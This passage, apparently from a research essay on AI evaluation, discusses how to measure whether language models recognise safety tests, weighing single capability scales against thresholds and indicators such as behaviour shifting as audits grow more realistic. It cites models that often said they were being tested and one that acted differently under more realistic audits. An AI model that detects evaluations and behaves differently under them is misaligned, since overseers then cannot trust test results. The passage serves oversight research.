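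Critique refinement, which has the tested model explain what makes a scenario look artificial, could provide a partial check. If the model's advice made tests look more realistic to *other* models, that would show it could see the flaws, regardless of its score when asked directly. Ahlqvist and colleagues didn't run this check because they used the tested model as both adviser and judge. They acknowledge that their method gives a model an opportunity to influence its own audit, but they saw no sign in the models' reasoning that any had done so.

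Researchers could also train a copy of the model on labelled examples of tests and real sessions. A large jump in its score after a little training would suggest that the model already had the ability to tell them apart, although the training could also have taught it new clues.

### Whether there is one ability to measure

Reporting a single horizon means assuming that one number can describe a model's situational awareness. Knowing facts about oneself, noticing a limit in one's own settings and recognising a test seem to be fairly different skills, and a company could train a model in one without affecting the others. Even within evaluation awareness, Heidari and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's internal signal and what it wrote.

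To find out whether a single scale is reasonable, researchers would have to give the same models many tasks of each kind. It would be reasonable if models that were good at one kind were also good at the others, after allowing for general ability. No published collection has results for enough models on enough of the same tasks to check this.

An alternative is to describe each task by several demands. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) uses a framework called ADeLe, which rates tasks on demands such as verbal comprehension. Human time is the basis of only one demand, "volume", which is proportional to the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs. A similar profile for situational awareness could rate how much a task depends on self-knowledge, on searching for clues and on knowing how researchers design tests. This would give up the single trend line,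 but it would show which part of the ability had changed.

The narrower ability to tell tests from real use is more likely to fit on one scale, and it is the ability developers most need to forecast. A horizon for this ability should have its own name, since it wouldn't measure situational awareness as a whole.

### Thresholds and separate indicators

Many safety decisions don't require a trend. For example, a developer deciding whether to trust a set of test results needs to know whether the model could recognise those tests, not how fast its ability to recognise tests is growing.

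*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) bases its safety argument on thresholds of this kind, using the eleven situational-awareness challenges and five tests of stealth. The argument requires tests easier than the dangerous behaviour, but not equal intervals, human baselines or a growth rate.

Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model frequently said it was being tested, which would have made the results unreliable.

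Checking a threshold also takes much less data than checking a trend. Suppose a developer accepted safety results only if the model picked out the test in fewer than 60% of matched pairs. If the model were guessing, about 155 independent pairs would give an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its rate was below 60%. The 60% is an arbitrary example, and a developer would have to justify its own threshold by showing that recognition below that level couldn't change the model's behaviour much.

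No single threshold covers everything that matters. Ahlqvist and colleagues report both how often a model mentions being tested and how often it can recognise a test when asked. Li and colleagues recommend publishing such scores with every safety evaluation. A developer could also report how often the model mistakes real use for a test, an internal signal of test awareness, and how much the model's behaviour changes when a test becomes more realistic.

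The last of these is closest to what developers are worried about, but it is hard to interpret. In the experiments by Ahlqvist and colleagues, more realistic audits produced more concerning behaviour from three models and less from GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's score fell partly because the more realistic audits put less pressure on the model and made harmful requests less openly, so they no longer provoked the drastic actions that had accounted for much of its score. A fair comparison would have to change the realism while keeping the temptation the same.

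The main drawback of thresholds is that they reduce warning time, since a developer learns that a model has crossed one only after building it. A series of thresholds would recover some of that time. A developer could keep sets of tests that take an analyst about 1, 8 and 64 minutes to recognise, and record when a model first passes 75% on each. If models passed the 1-minute set one year and the 8-minute set the next, the developer would have good reason to start replacing the 64-minute set, even without enough data to predict when models would pass it.
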